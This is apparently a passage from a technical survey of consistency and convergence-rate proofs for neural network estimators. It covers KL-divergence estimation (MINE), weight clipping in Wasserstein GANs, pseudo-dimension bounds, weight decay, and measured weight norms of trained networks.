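$$D(\mu\|\nu)=\sup_f\;\mathbb E_\mu[f]-\log\mathbb E_\nu[e^f].$$

For any $f$, this expression is at least as large as the previous one, because $\log z\le z-1$. It has the same problem with finite samples, because outputs of $\pm V$ can raise it to $2V$.

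The consistency proof assumes that the inputs and the weights both lie in compact sets.

1. Suppose first that $f^*\le V$. For a network $f\le V$, the objective falls short of the divergence by at most
$$\mathbb E_\mu|f^*-f|+e^V\,\mathbb E_\nu|f^*-f| .$$
Universal approximation provides a network that makes this as small as desired. For a shortfall of 0.1 with $V=5$, it is enough that the average error is 0.05 under $\mu$ and 0.00034 under $\nu$. If $f^*$ is unbounded, the proof cuts it off at a level beyond which little remains.

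2. The network's output is continuous in the weights and the inputs together, so compactness bounds it by some constant, again called $V$.

3. Compactness also gives a uniform law for $f$ and for $e^f$. Between $e^{-V}$ and $e^V$ the logarithm has slope at most $e^V$, so taking logarithms multiplies the sampling error by at most that factor.

4. The triangle inequality combines the approximation error with the sampling error.

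The result is weaker than consistency of a sieve estimate. Belghazi and colleagues call the estimator consistent if, for every $\epsilon$, some network brings the error below $\epsilon$ once the sample is large enough. The network may depend on $\epsilon$, and nothing specifies how it or the bound on its weights should grow with $n$. For any one network, the estimate converges to the best value within its class, which is generally below the true divergence. (The proof also treats the required sample size as a fixed number, although the uniform law only provides one that depends on the sample.)

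A second theorem in the paper states how many observations are needed for a given accuracy, and this number grows only polynomially in $V$. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in its proof. Belghazi and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to $e^f$ as if it had the same range as $f$. Correcting this directly replaces a factor of $V^2$ with one of order $e^{4V}$, so for $V=5$ the factor rises from 25 to about 485 million. The consistency proof does not use this step.

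Later variants kept the compact parameter set. For example, *A Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Robust Mutual Information Estimation*, a 2025 paper on a Bayesian version of MINE, assumes one in its consistency theorem. *On Mutual Information Neural Estimation for Localization* (2025) argues that universal approximation does not guarantee in practice that training will find a good network. It also notes that the trained estimate need not be a lower bound on the mutual information, although the exact variational formula gives a lower bound for every $f$.

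### Rates of convergence

Sreekumar, Zhang and Goldfeld (2021), in *Non-Asymptotic Performance Guarantees for Neural Estimation of f-Divergences*, supplied the missing growth rules for networks with one hidden layer. Their sigmoid networks have inner weights up to $\sqrt k\log k$, outer weights up to $2a/k$ and a constant up to $a$. If $a$ is large enough for the target, the expected error is of order

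$$\frac1{\sqrt k}+\sqrt{\frac kn},$$

which gives $n^{-1/4}$ for $k=\sqrt n$. With a million observations, that means 1,000 neurons and an error of about 0.03, ignoring constants.

Sreekumar and Goldfeld (2021), in *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences*, removed the factor $\sqrt k$ from the second term. Their main results use ReLU networks with an additional linear term,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^k\alpha_j\max(0,\gamma_j^\top x+\gamma_{0,j})+w^\top x+\alpha_0 ,$$

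where

$$|\alpha_j|\le\frac{2a}k,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^d|\gamma_{i,j}|\le1,\qquad |\gamma_{0,j}|\le1,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^d|w_i|\le a,\qquad |\alpha_0|\le a .$$

These limits form a parameter box that tightens as the network widens. The absolute outer weights of the neurons add up to at most $2a$, and for inputs in the cube $[0,1]^d$ the output never exceeds $6a$, whatever the width. An entropy argument for combinations of neurons with bounded total weight then gives an estimation error that doesn't depend on $k$. The expected error is of order

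$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+\frac{d^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $k=n$ the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, which Sreekumar and Goldfeld show is the minimax rate for these distributions. The same bound, with different constants, holds for the Donsker–Varadhan form and therefore for MINE.

The theorem assumes that a known constant $C$ bounds both the divergence and a version of Barron's Fourier content of $f^*$ that weights frequencies by their square. One can then set $a=C$. Barron's approximation result must control the largest error over all inputs here, because exponentiation can greatly amplify a large error in a small region. The Fourier content is finite if the logarithms of both densities have $\lfloor d/2\rfloor+3$ bounded derivatives (eight for ten inputs). Normal distributions restricted to the cube satisfy this smoothness condition, but densities that fall to zero somewhere in the cube do not.

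The constants also depend on $C$. Because outputs can reach $6C$, the proof has to allow for values of $e^f$ up to $e^{6C}$, which is about 400 for $C=1$ and 66 million for $C=3$.

If $C$ is unknown, Sreekumar and Goldfeld let $a$ grow like $\log\log k$. Then $e^{6a}$ is only $(\log k)^6$, and the estimation error increases by a factor of at most $(\log k)^7$. This increase matters little in the limit, but $(\log n)^7/\sqrt n$ does not fall below 1 until $n$ is about $3\times10^{24}$. The bound $a$ reaches 5 only when the network has about $3\times10^{64}$ neurons.

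Consistency alone requires only that $f^*$ be continuous. Every outer weight can then be as large as 1, but the number of neurons $k$ must stay below $\frac14(1-\rho)\log n$ for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1, so a million observations allow at most three. Outputs can reach $2k+1$, so $e^f$ can be of order $n^{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is just small enough for its sample average to converge.

Sreekumar and colleagues tested wider networks than this by comparing truncated normal distributions with uniform ones. They used 100,000 to 6.4 million observations and $k=n^{1/5}$, or 10 to 23 neurons. With two inputs, the estimates approached the true value from above, because fitting chance differences between the samples raises the objective. With ten inputs, they approached it from below because the network was too small. When the network had five times as many neurons, the ten-input estimates also converged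 from above.

Distributions on the whole space are harder because $f^*$ is usually unbounded. For two normal distributions with different variances, $f^*$ is quadratic, and a network with bounded outputs cannot approximate it everywhere. Sreekumar and Goldfeld set the network to zero outside a ball of radius $r$ and let both $r$ and $a$ grow. The estimation error then contains the factor $e^{3a(r+1)}$. For normal distributions with equal variance in every direction, the resulting bound falls more slowly than any negative power of $n$. With four inputs, its negative logarithm grows like $(\log n)^{1/4}$. For some other distributions with light tails, Sreekumar and Goldfeld obtain the rate $n^{-1/3}$ in any dimension.

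### A box for weights that training can find

All these theorems concern the exact maximiser. Foss and Lamperski (2025) account for the training algorithm in *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds*. They draw the inner weights of a ReLU network at random and train only the outer weights. The negative of the Donsker–Varadhan objective is then convex in the trained weights, so it has no poor local optima.

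Each step uses one new observation from each distribution. The algorithm moves the outer weights along an approximate gradient, then projects them onto a box by resetting any weight beyond $\pm A/k$ to the nearest limit. A running average estimates $\mathbb E_\nu[e^f]$, which appears in the denominator of the gradient. After $T$ steps, the averaged weights give an error of order $k^{-1/2}+T^{-1/3}$ with high probability if $f^*$ is smooth enough and $A$ is large enough for $f^*$.

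The proof needs the box because it limits how far a step can go wrong when $e^f$ is large. The box also determines the constants, which grow exponentially in $A$. For inputs of length at most 1 and $A=1$, the factor multiplying $T^{-1/3}$ is about 43,000, so bringing that term below 0.1 would take about $8\times10^{16}$ steps. In the experiments, the method was generally less accurate than an estimator from a standard software library.

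### Limits on estimating large mutual information

Part of this exponential requirement does not come from using networks. McAllester and Stratos consider methods that report a lower bound on the divergence, where the bound must hold with high probability for every pair of distributions. Even when $\mu$ is known exactly, such a method cannot reliably report a bound greater than $\log n$ from $n$ observations of $\nu$.

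The proof uses a mixture $\tilde\nu$ that draws from $\mu$ with probability $1/n$ and from $\nu$ otherwise. Its density is at least $p/n$, so $D(\mu\|\tilde\nu)\le\log n$. But with probability at least $\frac14$, a sample of size $n$ from $\tilde\nu$ contains no draws from $\mu$, and it is then distributed like a sample from $\nu$. A method that often returned more than $\log n$ for $\nu$ would therefore be wrong too often for $\tilde\nu$.

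With a million observations, $\log n$ is 13.8. For mutual information, where the method uses only pairs, McAllester and Stratos obtain a limit of $2\log n+5$, or 32.6 for a million pairs. Certifying 100 nats would require about $4\times10^{20}$ pairs. This limit is compatible with the $n^{-1/2}$ rate of Sreekumar and Goldfeld, because they assume a known bound $C$ on the divergence and their constants depend on $C$.

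Estimates that don't use a neural network can also have a ceiling of this kind. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), the standard entropy estimate for binary vectors levels off at $\log_2 1000$, about 10 bits, with 1,000 samples, while the true entropy keeps rising with the length of the vectors.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that the variance is large even if the network has already found the correct density ratio. The ratio has mean 1 under $\nu$, and by Jensen's inequality

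$$\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\Big(\frac pq\Big)^2\Big]=\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\frac pq\Big]\ge e^{D(\mu\|\nu)} .$$

Its average over $n$ observations therefore has variance at least $(e^D-1)/n$. For normal variables the variance is $(e^{2D}-1)/n$. In the example with twenty pairs and 16.6 nats, reducing the standard deviation to 1, the size of the mean, would take about $2.7\times10^{14}$ observations.

Song and Ermon reduce the variance by clipping $e^f$ between $e^{-\tau}$ and $e^\tau$ in the second term of the Donsker–Varadhan form. This introduces bias and leaves the first term unbounded, so the clipped objective cannot be used alone to train the network. For example, a constant function $f=c$ with $c>\tau$ gives the value $c-\tau$, which grows without limit as $c$ increases. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) describes the estimator as generally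 unstable because the clipping affects only one term. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation for Channel Coding* (2020) proposes an estimator that keeps the network's outputs between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ throughout.

Diffusion-based estimators avoid averaging $e^f$. They gradually add noise to the data, learn the gradients of the log densities, and compute mutual information from squared differences between these gradients. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, note that such methods do not have the ceiling of variational estimators at high mutual information. In their benchmark, nonparametric, variational and generative methods each did best in some settings. The theorem of McAllester and Stratos implies that diffusion-based methods also cannot guarantee a large lower bound for all distributions, though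 they can still be accurate on some.

### Other divergences and weight clipping

Sreekumar and Goldfeld also treat three divergences whose variational forms replace $e^f-1$ with another function of $f$. The table gives the number of neurons their consistency theorems allow on the cube when every outer weight can be as large as 1. It also gives the error rate for suitable densities when the necessary constants are known.

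| Divergence | Replaces $e^f-1$ | Best $f$ | Neurons, up to a constant | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $e^f-1$ | $\log(p/q)$ | $(1-\rho)\log n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Chi-squared | $f+f^2/4$ | $2(p/q-1)$ | $n^{(1-\rho)/5}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Squared Hellinger | $f/(1-f)$, with $f<1$ | $1-\sqrt{q/p}$ | $n^{(1-\rho)/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Total variation | $f$, with outputs between $-1$ and 1 | $1$ or $-1$ | $n^{(1-\rho)/2}$ | $n^{-s/(2(s+d+2))}$ |

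Total variation allows the most neurons for consistency but has the slowest rate. Its definition bounds the network's outputs, so the objective never exceeds 2. But the best function jumps from $-1$ to 1 wherever the densities cross, which makes its Fourier content infinite. The proof smooths the jump and reduces the smoothing as the network grows, so $a$ must grow as a power of $k$. In the table, $s$ is between 0 and 1 and measures the regularity of the boundary between the regions where each density is larger. For four inputs and $s=1$ the rate is $n^{-1/14}$, so reducing the error tenfold requires $10^{14}$ times as much data.

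The Wasserstein distance has the same linear objective, $\mathbb E_\mu[f]-\mathbb E_\nu[f]$, but limits the slope of $f$ to 1 rather than limiting the size of $f$. Doubling $f$ doubles the objective, so without a constraint on $f$ the supremum is infinite for any two different distributions, even with unlimited data.

Martin Arjovsky, Soumith Chintala and Léon Bottou used this distance in 2017 to train generative adversarial networks. In these systems, one network generates artificial data, such as images, and a second network, the critic, supplies the function $f$ that compares them with real data. To limit the critic's slope, they clipped its weights after every training step, setting any weight outside a fixed interval, typically from $-0.01$ to $0.01$, to the nearest endpoint.

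Weight clipping keeps the parameters in a box that does not expand with the sample. This bounds the network's slope by some constant $L$, so the objective is at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance. But the box contains only some of the functions with slope at most $L$. With more data, the best value converges to the supremum over the box, which generally isn't a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance.

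The slope that the box permits also depends heavily on the architecture. A layer that connects $W$ neurons to $W$ others, with weights of at most 0.01, can stretch a vector by a factor of at most $0.01W$, which is 0.5 for 50 neurons and 5 for 500. Over ten such layers, the limits are about 0.001 and 10 million.

Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called clipping a terrible way to limit the slope. The critic's weights can take a long time to reach their limits if the interval is wide, and the gradients can vanish in deep networks if it is narrow. Later in 2017, Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipped critics learned overly simple functions and that many of their weights ended up at the ends of the interval. They instead penalised the critic when the length of its gradient with respect to the input differed from 1, which controls the slope without limiting individual weights.

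## Proofs without an explicit bound, and the weights of trained networks

Many proofs set no limit on the weights in advance. Instead, they clip the network's outputs, penalize large weights, or bound how far training can move the weights. Each approach has its own assumptions, some of which still restrict the weights.

### Clipping the outputs of ReLU networks

ReLU networks of a fixed size have limited capacity whatever their weights. The usual measure of capacity is the pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to functions with numerical outputs. It is the largest number of inputs that can each be given a threshold so that, for every way of labelling the inputs "above" or "not above", some network in the class has outputs that match all the labels. Unlike the fat-shattering dimension, it does not require the outputs to be a minimum distance from the thresholds.

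*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a ReLU network with $P$ weights in $L$ layers has pseudo-dimension at most of order $PL\log P$. The proof counts sign patterns layer by layer.

1. Fix $m$ inputs and let the weights vary. Whether a first-layer neuron is active at a given input depends on the sign of an expression that is linear in its weights.

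2. These signs divide the space of all weights into regions. Within a region, each first-layer neuron is either active or inactive at each input, so the sums that enter the second layer are polynomials of degree 2 in the weights.

3. The signs of these polynomials divide each region further, and a lemma of Warren limits the number of pieces. The same step works for every later layer, with the degree rising by one each time.

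4. If layer $i$ has $k_i$ neurons and $P_i$ is the number of weights up to and including that layer, the signs of the output form at most
$$\prod_{i=1}^{L}2\Big(\frac{2e\,m\,k_i\,i}{P_i}\Big)^{P_i}$$
patterns for large enough $m$. This grows like a power of $m$, while shattering requires $2^m$ patterns, so $m$ cannot be too large.

The count does not depend on the size of the weights, because it covers the whole weight space. The explicit bound is about 6,400 for the earlier network, which has ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and 231 weights.

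Clipping the outputs at $\pm B$ does not increase the pseudo-dimension, since a clipped output exceeds a level between $-B$ and $B$ exactly when the unclipped output does. If the pseudo-dimension is at most $h$ and $n\ge h$, a standard result bounds the covering number at the observed inputs by

$$\log N(r)\le h\log\frac{2eBn}{hr}.$$

This replaces the step of rounding the weights to a grid in the proofs for a parameter box. Clipping is still necessary because no finite list covers a class with unbounded outputs.

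With a million observations, $B=5$ and $r=0.1$, the new bound is about 68,000 for the example network. Rounding gives a smaller bound, about 2,600 if no weight exceeds 1 and about 64,000 if the weights can be as large as the largest 32-bit number. A direct count reduces the 64,000 to about 5,100, the natural logarithm of $2^{7392}$, because 231 weights of 32 bits each have at most $2^{7392}$ settings. For this network, using the pseudo-dimension removes a condition from the theorem but does not improve the guarantee for any weights stored in 32 bits.

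The factor $L$ in the bound is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues construct networks that store labels in the binary digits of some weights and use the later layers to read them out. One of these networks has 103 layers and 1,642 weights, and it shatters 20,000 points by storing 20 digits in each of 1,000 weights.

### Regression with clipped outputs

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, use the pseudo-dimension to bound the error of deep ReLU networks with unrestricted weights. They assume that the responses and the true function lie between $-B$ and $B$ for some known $B$, and they fit the network subject to outputs between $-2B$ and $2B$. With probability at least $1-e^{-\gamma}$, the squared error is at most a constant times

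$$\frac{PL\log P}{n}\log n+\frac{\log\log n+\gamma}{n}+\epsilon^2 ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest approximation error at any input. As in the sharper argument for bounded responses, the first term has $n$ and not $\sqrt n$ in the denominator.

Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, don't need to know a bound on the responses. They fit the network without constraints and then clip its output at $B_n=c\log n$.

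1. They assume that the tails of the responses are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. All $n$ responses then lie between $-B_n$ and $B_n$ with high probability. (The largest of a million standard normal values is usually about 5, while $\log n$ is 13.8.)

2. If $y_i$ lies in this range, clipping can only move the prediction at $x_i$ closer to $y_i$.

3. The clipped fit therefore has an average loss no larger than that of the original fit, and so no larger than that of the best approximating network.

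4. The uniform law is now necessary only for clipped networks, whose covering numbers are finite.

Kohler and Langer assume for simplicity that a minimiser exists, but they note that an approximate one is enough, which matters because some deep ReLU networks have no best fit.

For a target of smoothness $s$, they let the depth grow like $\log n$ and the width like $n^{d/(2(2s+d))}$. Ignoring logarithms, the number of weights is the square of the width, so the estimation error is of order $n^{d/(2s+d)}/n=n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. The squared approximation error has the same order, so the bound is the minimax rate times $(\log n)^6$. Without logarithmic factors, the rate for four inputs and $s=1$ is $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/5}$ in the main theorem of Farrell and colleagues, who relied on an older approximation result. At a million observations $(\log n)^6$ is about 7 million, so the bound has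 no direct use at such sample sizes.

Kohler and Langer prove the same rate for networks of constant width and growing depth. With $P$ weights, these networks approximate the target to within order $P^{-2s/d}$, the square of the error in earlier constructions. But their depth is proportional to $P$, so their pseudo-dimension is of order $P^2$ and the regression rate does not improve.

The results in both papers require the number of weights to stay small relative to the sample size, and neither result covers a network that can fit all the noise.

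### Penalties

A penalty can control very wide networks without fixing a limit in advance. Zhan and Xia (2024), in *Consistency for Large Neural Networks*, minimise

$$R_n(f)+\lambda_n\sum_{j=1}^k|\alpha_j|$$

over sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and unrestricted inner weights. They assume normal noise and a target with Barron's Fourier content at most $C$. If $\lambda_n$ is a suitable multiple of $\log n\sqrt{d/n}$, then with high probability the squared error at the sample inputs satisfies

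$$\|\hat f-f_0\|^2+\frac{\lambda_n}2\sum_{j=1}^k|\hat\alpha_j|\le c_d\Big(\frac{4C^2}k+\log n\sqrt{\frac dn}\Big),$$

where $c_d$ depends only on the number of inputs. Since the second term on the right does not contain $k$, the network may have $e^n$ neurons and still be consistent.

The inequality also limits the fitted weights. Once $k$ exceeds $1/\lambda_n$, the right side is at most a constant times $\lambda_n$. The argument that Shi and colleagues use for their penalised estimator then shows that the sum of the absolute outer weights stays below a constant, which nobody chose and which depends on the unknown $C$.

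Zhan and Xia conclude that larger networks have smaller errors, but their theorem compares only upper bounds on the errors. With $C=5$ and a million observations, the bound for an infinitely wide network is about an eighth of the bound for 1,000 neurons, but either network could have the larger true error. In their simulation with 1,024 observations and up to 3,325 neurons in the first hidden layer, the error under the best penalty did fall as the network grew.

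Some penalised estimators also keep an explicit bound. Krzyżak and Linder (1998), in *Radial Basis Function Networks and Complexity Regularization in Function Learning*, use a penalty to choose the number of neurons, each of which responds to the distance of the input from a centre. The sum of the absolute outer weights has a fixed bound, while the centres and widths are free. Barron's version of this method needed a limit on the inner weights that depended on the sample size, and it searched only a grid of weights. Krzyżak and Linder avoid both restrictions by measuring differences between functions only at the observed inputs.

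Shen and Lin (2022), in *Consistency of Neural Networks with Regularization*, penalise the sum of all absolute weights but still restrict the weights to a compact set at each sample size. They also assume that all weight vectors for the same function have the same penalty. The earlier example with a superfluous neuron violates this assumption, because the outer weights 1 and 2 give the same function as 10 and $-7$, but the absolute values add up to 3 for the first pair and 17 for the second. Shen and Lin therefore draw on the theory of minimal networks, which have no superfluous neurons, but this excludes the oversized networks for which a penalty is most useful.

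### Gradient descent that stays near its start

Other proofs concern the network that gradient descent produces. In *Convergence rates for shallow neural networks learned by gradient descent*, Braun, Kohler and colleagues draw the inner weights of a sigmoid network at random and then train all the weights on a regularised loss. If the target's Fourier transform decays fast enough, about $n^{1.75}$ steps of size $n^{-1.25}$ give a squared error of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 observations, that is about 10 million steps of size 0.00001.

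This result does not require training the inner weights. Braun and colleagues prove the same rate for an estimate that keeps the inner weights at their random values and fits the outer weights by ordinary least squares. In many of their simulations, this simpler estimate was more accurate than networks trained in the usual way.

Drews and Kohler (2022), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, extend the approach to networks with far more weights than observations. Their network is a sum of many small sigmoid networks. The outer weights start at zero and the inner weights at random values within a given range. With its outputs clipped, the estimate is consistent for every distribution in which the response has a finite second moment.

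A short calculation limits how far the weights move. Let $F$ be the regularised loss, and let $H$ bound how fast its gradient changes near the starting weights $w_0$. With steps of size $1/H$:

1. Each step lowers $F$ by at least $\|\nabla F\|^2/(2H)$.

2. The step has length $\|\nabla F\|/H$, so its squared length is at most $2/H$ times the decrease in $F$.

3. All the decreases together cannot exceed $F(w_0)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights after $T$ steps satisfy
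$$\|w_T-w_0\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2T}{H}F(w_0)} .$$

Drews and Kohler take $T$ proportional to $H\log n$. If the proportionality constant is 1, the sample has a million observations and the mean squared response is 4, the whole weight vector moves by at most 10.5, regardless of the number of weights.

The weights therefore remain in a set known in advance, and the proof bounds the covering number of that set. The logarithm of this number grows roughly like $A^d$, where $A$ is the size of the first-layer weights. It does not depend directly on the number of neurons, because bounded derivatives already limit the covering number of smooth functions. The starting range is $n^\tau$ with $\tau<1/(d+1)$, which keeps $A^d$ well below $n$. The starting values and the number of steps thus again impose a growth condition on the weights.

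The other conditions are far from what is used in practice. If the constants are set to one, they give about 7 million small networks and $10^{36}$ gradient steps for one input, two layers in each small network and 1,000 observations.

Kohler and Krzyżak (2024), in *Rate of convergence of over-parametrized deep neural network regression estimates*, obtain nearly the minimax rate for stochastic gradient descent with one observation per step. They again bound the weights explicitly. After every step, the algorithm moves the outer weights back into a bounded set and keeps the inner weights within a distance of order $\log n$ of their initial values. The number of small networks is polynomial in $n$, but for one input and $s=1$ it must grow faster than $n^{1440}$.

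When the inner weights are fixed, the remaining difficulty is in the outer weights. Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva (2026), in *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, show that restricting the inner weights to a compact set makes this difficulty worse. As the number of neurons grows, some become almost identical. The data then barely determine how to divide the outer weight between them, and large weights of opposite sign can nearly cancel.

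They measure this by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of the neurons' outputs. For $k$ neurons, this eigenvalue is at most of order $k^{-2/q}$, where $q$ reflects the dimension of the set of inner weights. The result also applies to trained inner weights if they stay in the set. Ballarin and colleagues add a penalty on the squared outer weights, and the estimation error then depends on an effective number of neurons. For $q=2$, 10,000 neurons and a penalty of 1 in their scaling, this number is about 100, ignoring constants.

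### Fits that pass through every observation

A network can fit all the noise in its training data and still be consistent at new inputs. With one continuously distributed input, one can start from any consistent estimate and add a narrow triangular spike at each observation that moves the curve to the observed response. With 10,000 observations and spikes of width $10^{-8}$, the spikes add only about 0.00003 times the noise variance to the squared error. Their slopes are of order $10^8$, so this fit needs very large weights.

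The trick fails when individual inputs have positive probability. Suppose there are as many equally likely inputs as observations. In a large sample, about 37% of the inputs then occur exactly once, and a fit that matches the response at each of these inputs has an expected squared error of at least 0.37 times the noise variance. Drews and Kohler cite a general theorem of this kind to explain why zero training loss does not establish consistency.

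Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, claim that a wide or deep classification network is consistent for every distribution when it minimises the logistic loss and classifies all training points correctly. The weights still have a bound, which is an unspecified increasing function of the sample size, and the proof relies on compactness.

As stated, the theorem seems to need a rule for choosing among minimisers. Suppose the input is uniform on $[0,1]$ and every label is positive. A network with $n$ ReLU neurons can equal 1 at every training point and drop to $-1$ in a quarter of the gaps between them, because each drop takes four neurons. It then misclassifies roughly a quarter of new inputs. Ko and Huo rescale the outputs to lie between $-1$ and 1, so both this network and the constant 1, which makes no mistakes, minimise the logistic loss on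 the sample.

### Convenience or idealisation

In one view, the explicit bound only makes the proofs easier. Farrell and colleagues point out that leaving the weights unrestricted is standard practice, and Shen and colleagues call their own bound a theoretical simplification. The results with clipped outputs support this view for networks that are small relative to the sample.

The other view is that the bound simplifies what practitioners do. They rarely set $V$ or $M$, but they penalise weights, stop training early and use small steps. For networks large enough to fit the noise, all the consistency proofs above confine the weights in some way. Farrell and colleagues doubt that explicit regularisation is necessary, because stochastic gradient descent often finds good solutions without it, but the algorithm then still has to select the fit.

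Weight decay comes closest to a parameter box. In AdamW, a widely used training method that Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter introduced in 2017, every step shrinks each weight slightly and then adds a normalised update $u_t$:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)w_t-\eta u_t .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. If $|u_t|\le1$, a weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$ can never leave that interval, because $(1-\eta\lambda)/\lambda+\eta=1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$ the limit is 10. (Single updates can be larger than 1, up to about 7.3 with common settings, but only after unusual sequences of gradients.)

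In 2024, Shuo Xie and Zhiyuan Li proved that, under mild conditions on the learning rate, if AdamW with exact gradients converges, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to $|w|\le1/\lambda$ for every weight. This is the same constrained problem as in the sieve proofs, but first-order conditions do not guarantee a global minimum, and $1/\lambda$ grows with the sample only if someone lowers $\lambda$.

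The weights also usually stay far inside the box. If the updates had size 1 and independent random signs, a typical weight would settle at a magnitude of about $\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, or 0.04 for $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$. A $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix with every weight at the limit of 10 would have a Frobenius norm of about 41,000. Weight decay therefore supplies a compact set, but the box alone gives only a loose bound on the norms.

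### Norms measured after training

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter measured how a network's weights change with the amount of training data in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained ReLU networks with five layers of 1,024 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, using one image per gradient step. To make results from training sets of different sizes comparable, they stopped training once the correct digit's score exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99% of the training images.

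The distance of the weights from their starting values and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew with the training set size $n$. The test error fell roughly like $n^{-0.43}$, while two leading error bounds based on norms rose roughly like $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error fell by more than half and the bounds became nearly five times as large. The bounds performed less badly with larger batches of images, but they still did not follow the test error.

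Those bounds divide a measure of weight size by $\sqrt n$, so for the bounds to rise like $n^{0.68}$, the measure must have grown like $n^{1.18}$. A sieve can allow norms to grow, but these bounds would tend to zero only if the measure grew more slowly than $n^{0.5}$.

Later work supported the finding about norms but disputed the wider conclusion about uniform laws. In 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks and found that many norm-based measures correlated negatively with how well the networks generalised. In 2020, Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy showed that one can still use a uniform law by comparing the trained network with a simpler substitute, because the law then has to hold only for the substitutes.

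Norms can also grow because training continues. When a network can classify all training examples correctly, the logistic loss has no minimum, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights. With a single weight, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, and continuous-time gradient descent from $w=0$ gives

$$w+e^w=t+1 .$$

The weight is about 13.8 at time one million and 27.6 at time $10^{12}$. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the weights of linear classifiers also grow logarithmically, and that their direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended much of this to ReLU networks without constant terms.

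This growth need not loosen bounds like Bartlett's for classification, which depend on the norm divided by the margin, because the margin grows along with the norm. In the one-weight example, the ratio is always 1. Under a limit $V$ on the weight, the best fit is $w=V$. The limit changes the predicted probability, which is 0.993 for $V=5$, but not the predicted class. Nagarajan and Kolter held the margin requirement fixed, so prolonged training to ever larger margins does not explain the growth they found.

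### Transformers with enforced bounds

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), Laker Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and kept the norms of the weight matrices within limits throughout training instead of measuring the weights afterwards. They also altered the architecture so that the limits for the parts combine into a guaranteed limit on how much the whole network's output can change per unit change in the input.

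They obtained better results with the optimiser Muon than with AdamW. Muon's updates have a spectral norm of about 1, so the argument used for AdamW applies to whole matrices. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ then limits the spectral norm of each matrix to about $1/\lambda$.

| Model and data | Guaranteed limit | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million weights, Shakespeare | 2 | 60% |
| 145 million weights, internet text | 10 | 21% |
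| 145 million weights, internet text | $10^{264}$ | 39.4% |

Accuracy is the share of text units that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. The accuracy of 39.4% matches that of an ordinary model of similar size. On internet text, the model with a limit of 10 was therefore about half as accurate as the ordinary one.

The limit of $10^{264}$ is an upper bound that multiplies the worst cases of many layers, and the network's actual sensitivity may be far smaller. The limit is useless as a statistical guarantee, because an error bound proportional to $K/\sqrt n$ with $K=10^{264}$ would need more than $10^{528}$ observations to be informative. The result for the limit of 10 does not prove that accurate transformers must be highly sensitive. The accuracy could be low because the permitted class contains no better network, because the norm product excludes good networks with low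 actual sensitivity, or because training did not find a better network within the class.

### Trained networks and theorems about exact minimisers

Measurements like these can show whether a particular trained network meets the conditions of a consistency theorem. They cannot refute the theorems themselves, which concern networks that minimise or nearly minimise the average loss.

The uniform law applies more widely than the theorems built on it. It covers every function in the class, so a trained network $f$ with weights inside the limits satisfies

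$$R(f)\le R_n(f)+\Delta_n$$

even if training stopped at a poor local minimum. One may also choose the limit after looking at the weights. It is enough to apply the law to $V=1,2,4,\dots$ with failure probabilities $\delta/2,\delta/4,\delta/8,\dots$ and use the smallest $V$ that contains the network. For $V=1{,}024$, this adds only about 7.6 to the logarithm of the covering number.

The inequality compares the network's risk with its average loss. Consistency also requires that average loss to come close to the lowest in the class, which small weights do not ensure. For example, a network whose weights are all zero satisfies every limit on the weights but predicts zero everywhere.

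When $\Delta_n$ is large, the inequality gives no information, although the network may still predict well. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which no choice of limits on the weights would help. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden neurons to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, with the spheres having radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as the training set grew. They then projected each training point onto the other sphere and switched its label. The new points are as typical of the distribution as the old ones, but the network misclassified all of them. Any class that contains the networks this training produces therefore has a large gap between sample average and risk on some typical samples.

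Those networks had far more weights than training examples. If a ReLU network is small relative to the sample and its outputs are clipped, the pseudo-dimension controls $\Delta_n$ for all weights, so the measured size of the weights does not matter for the estimation error. It remains unknown how far the average loss of a trained network of this kind lies above the minimum.
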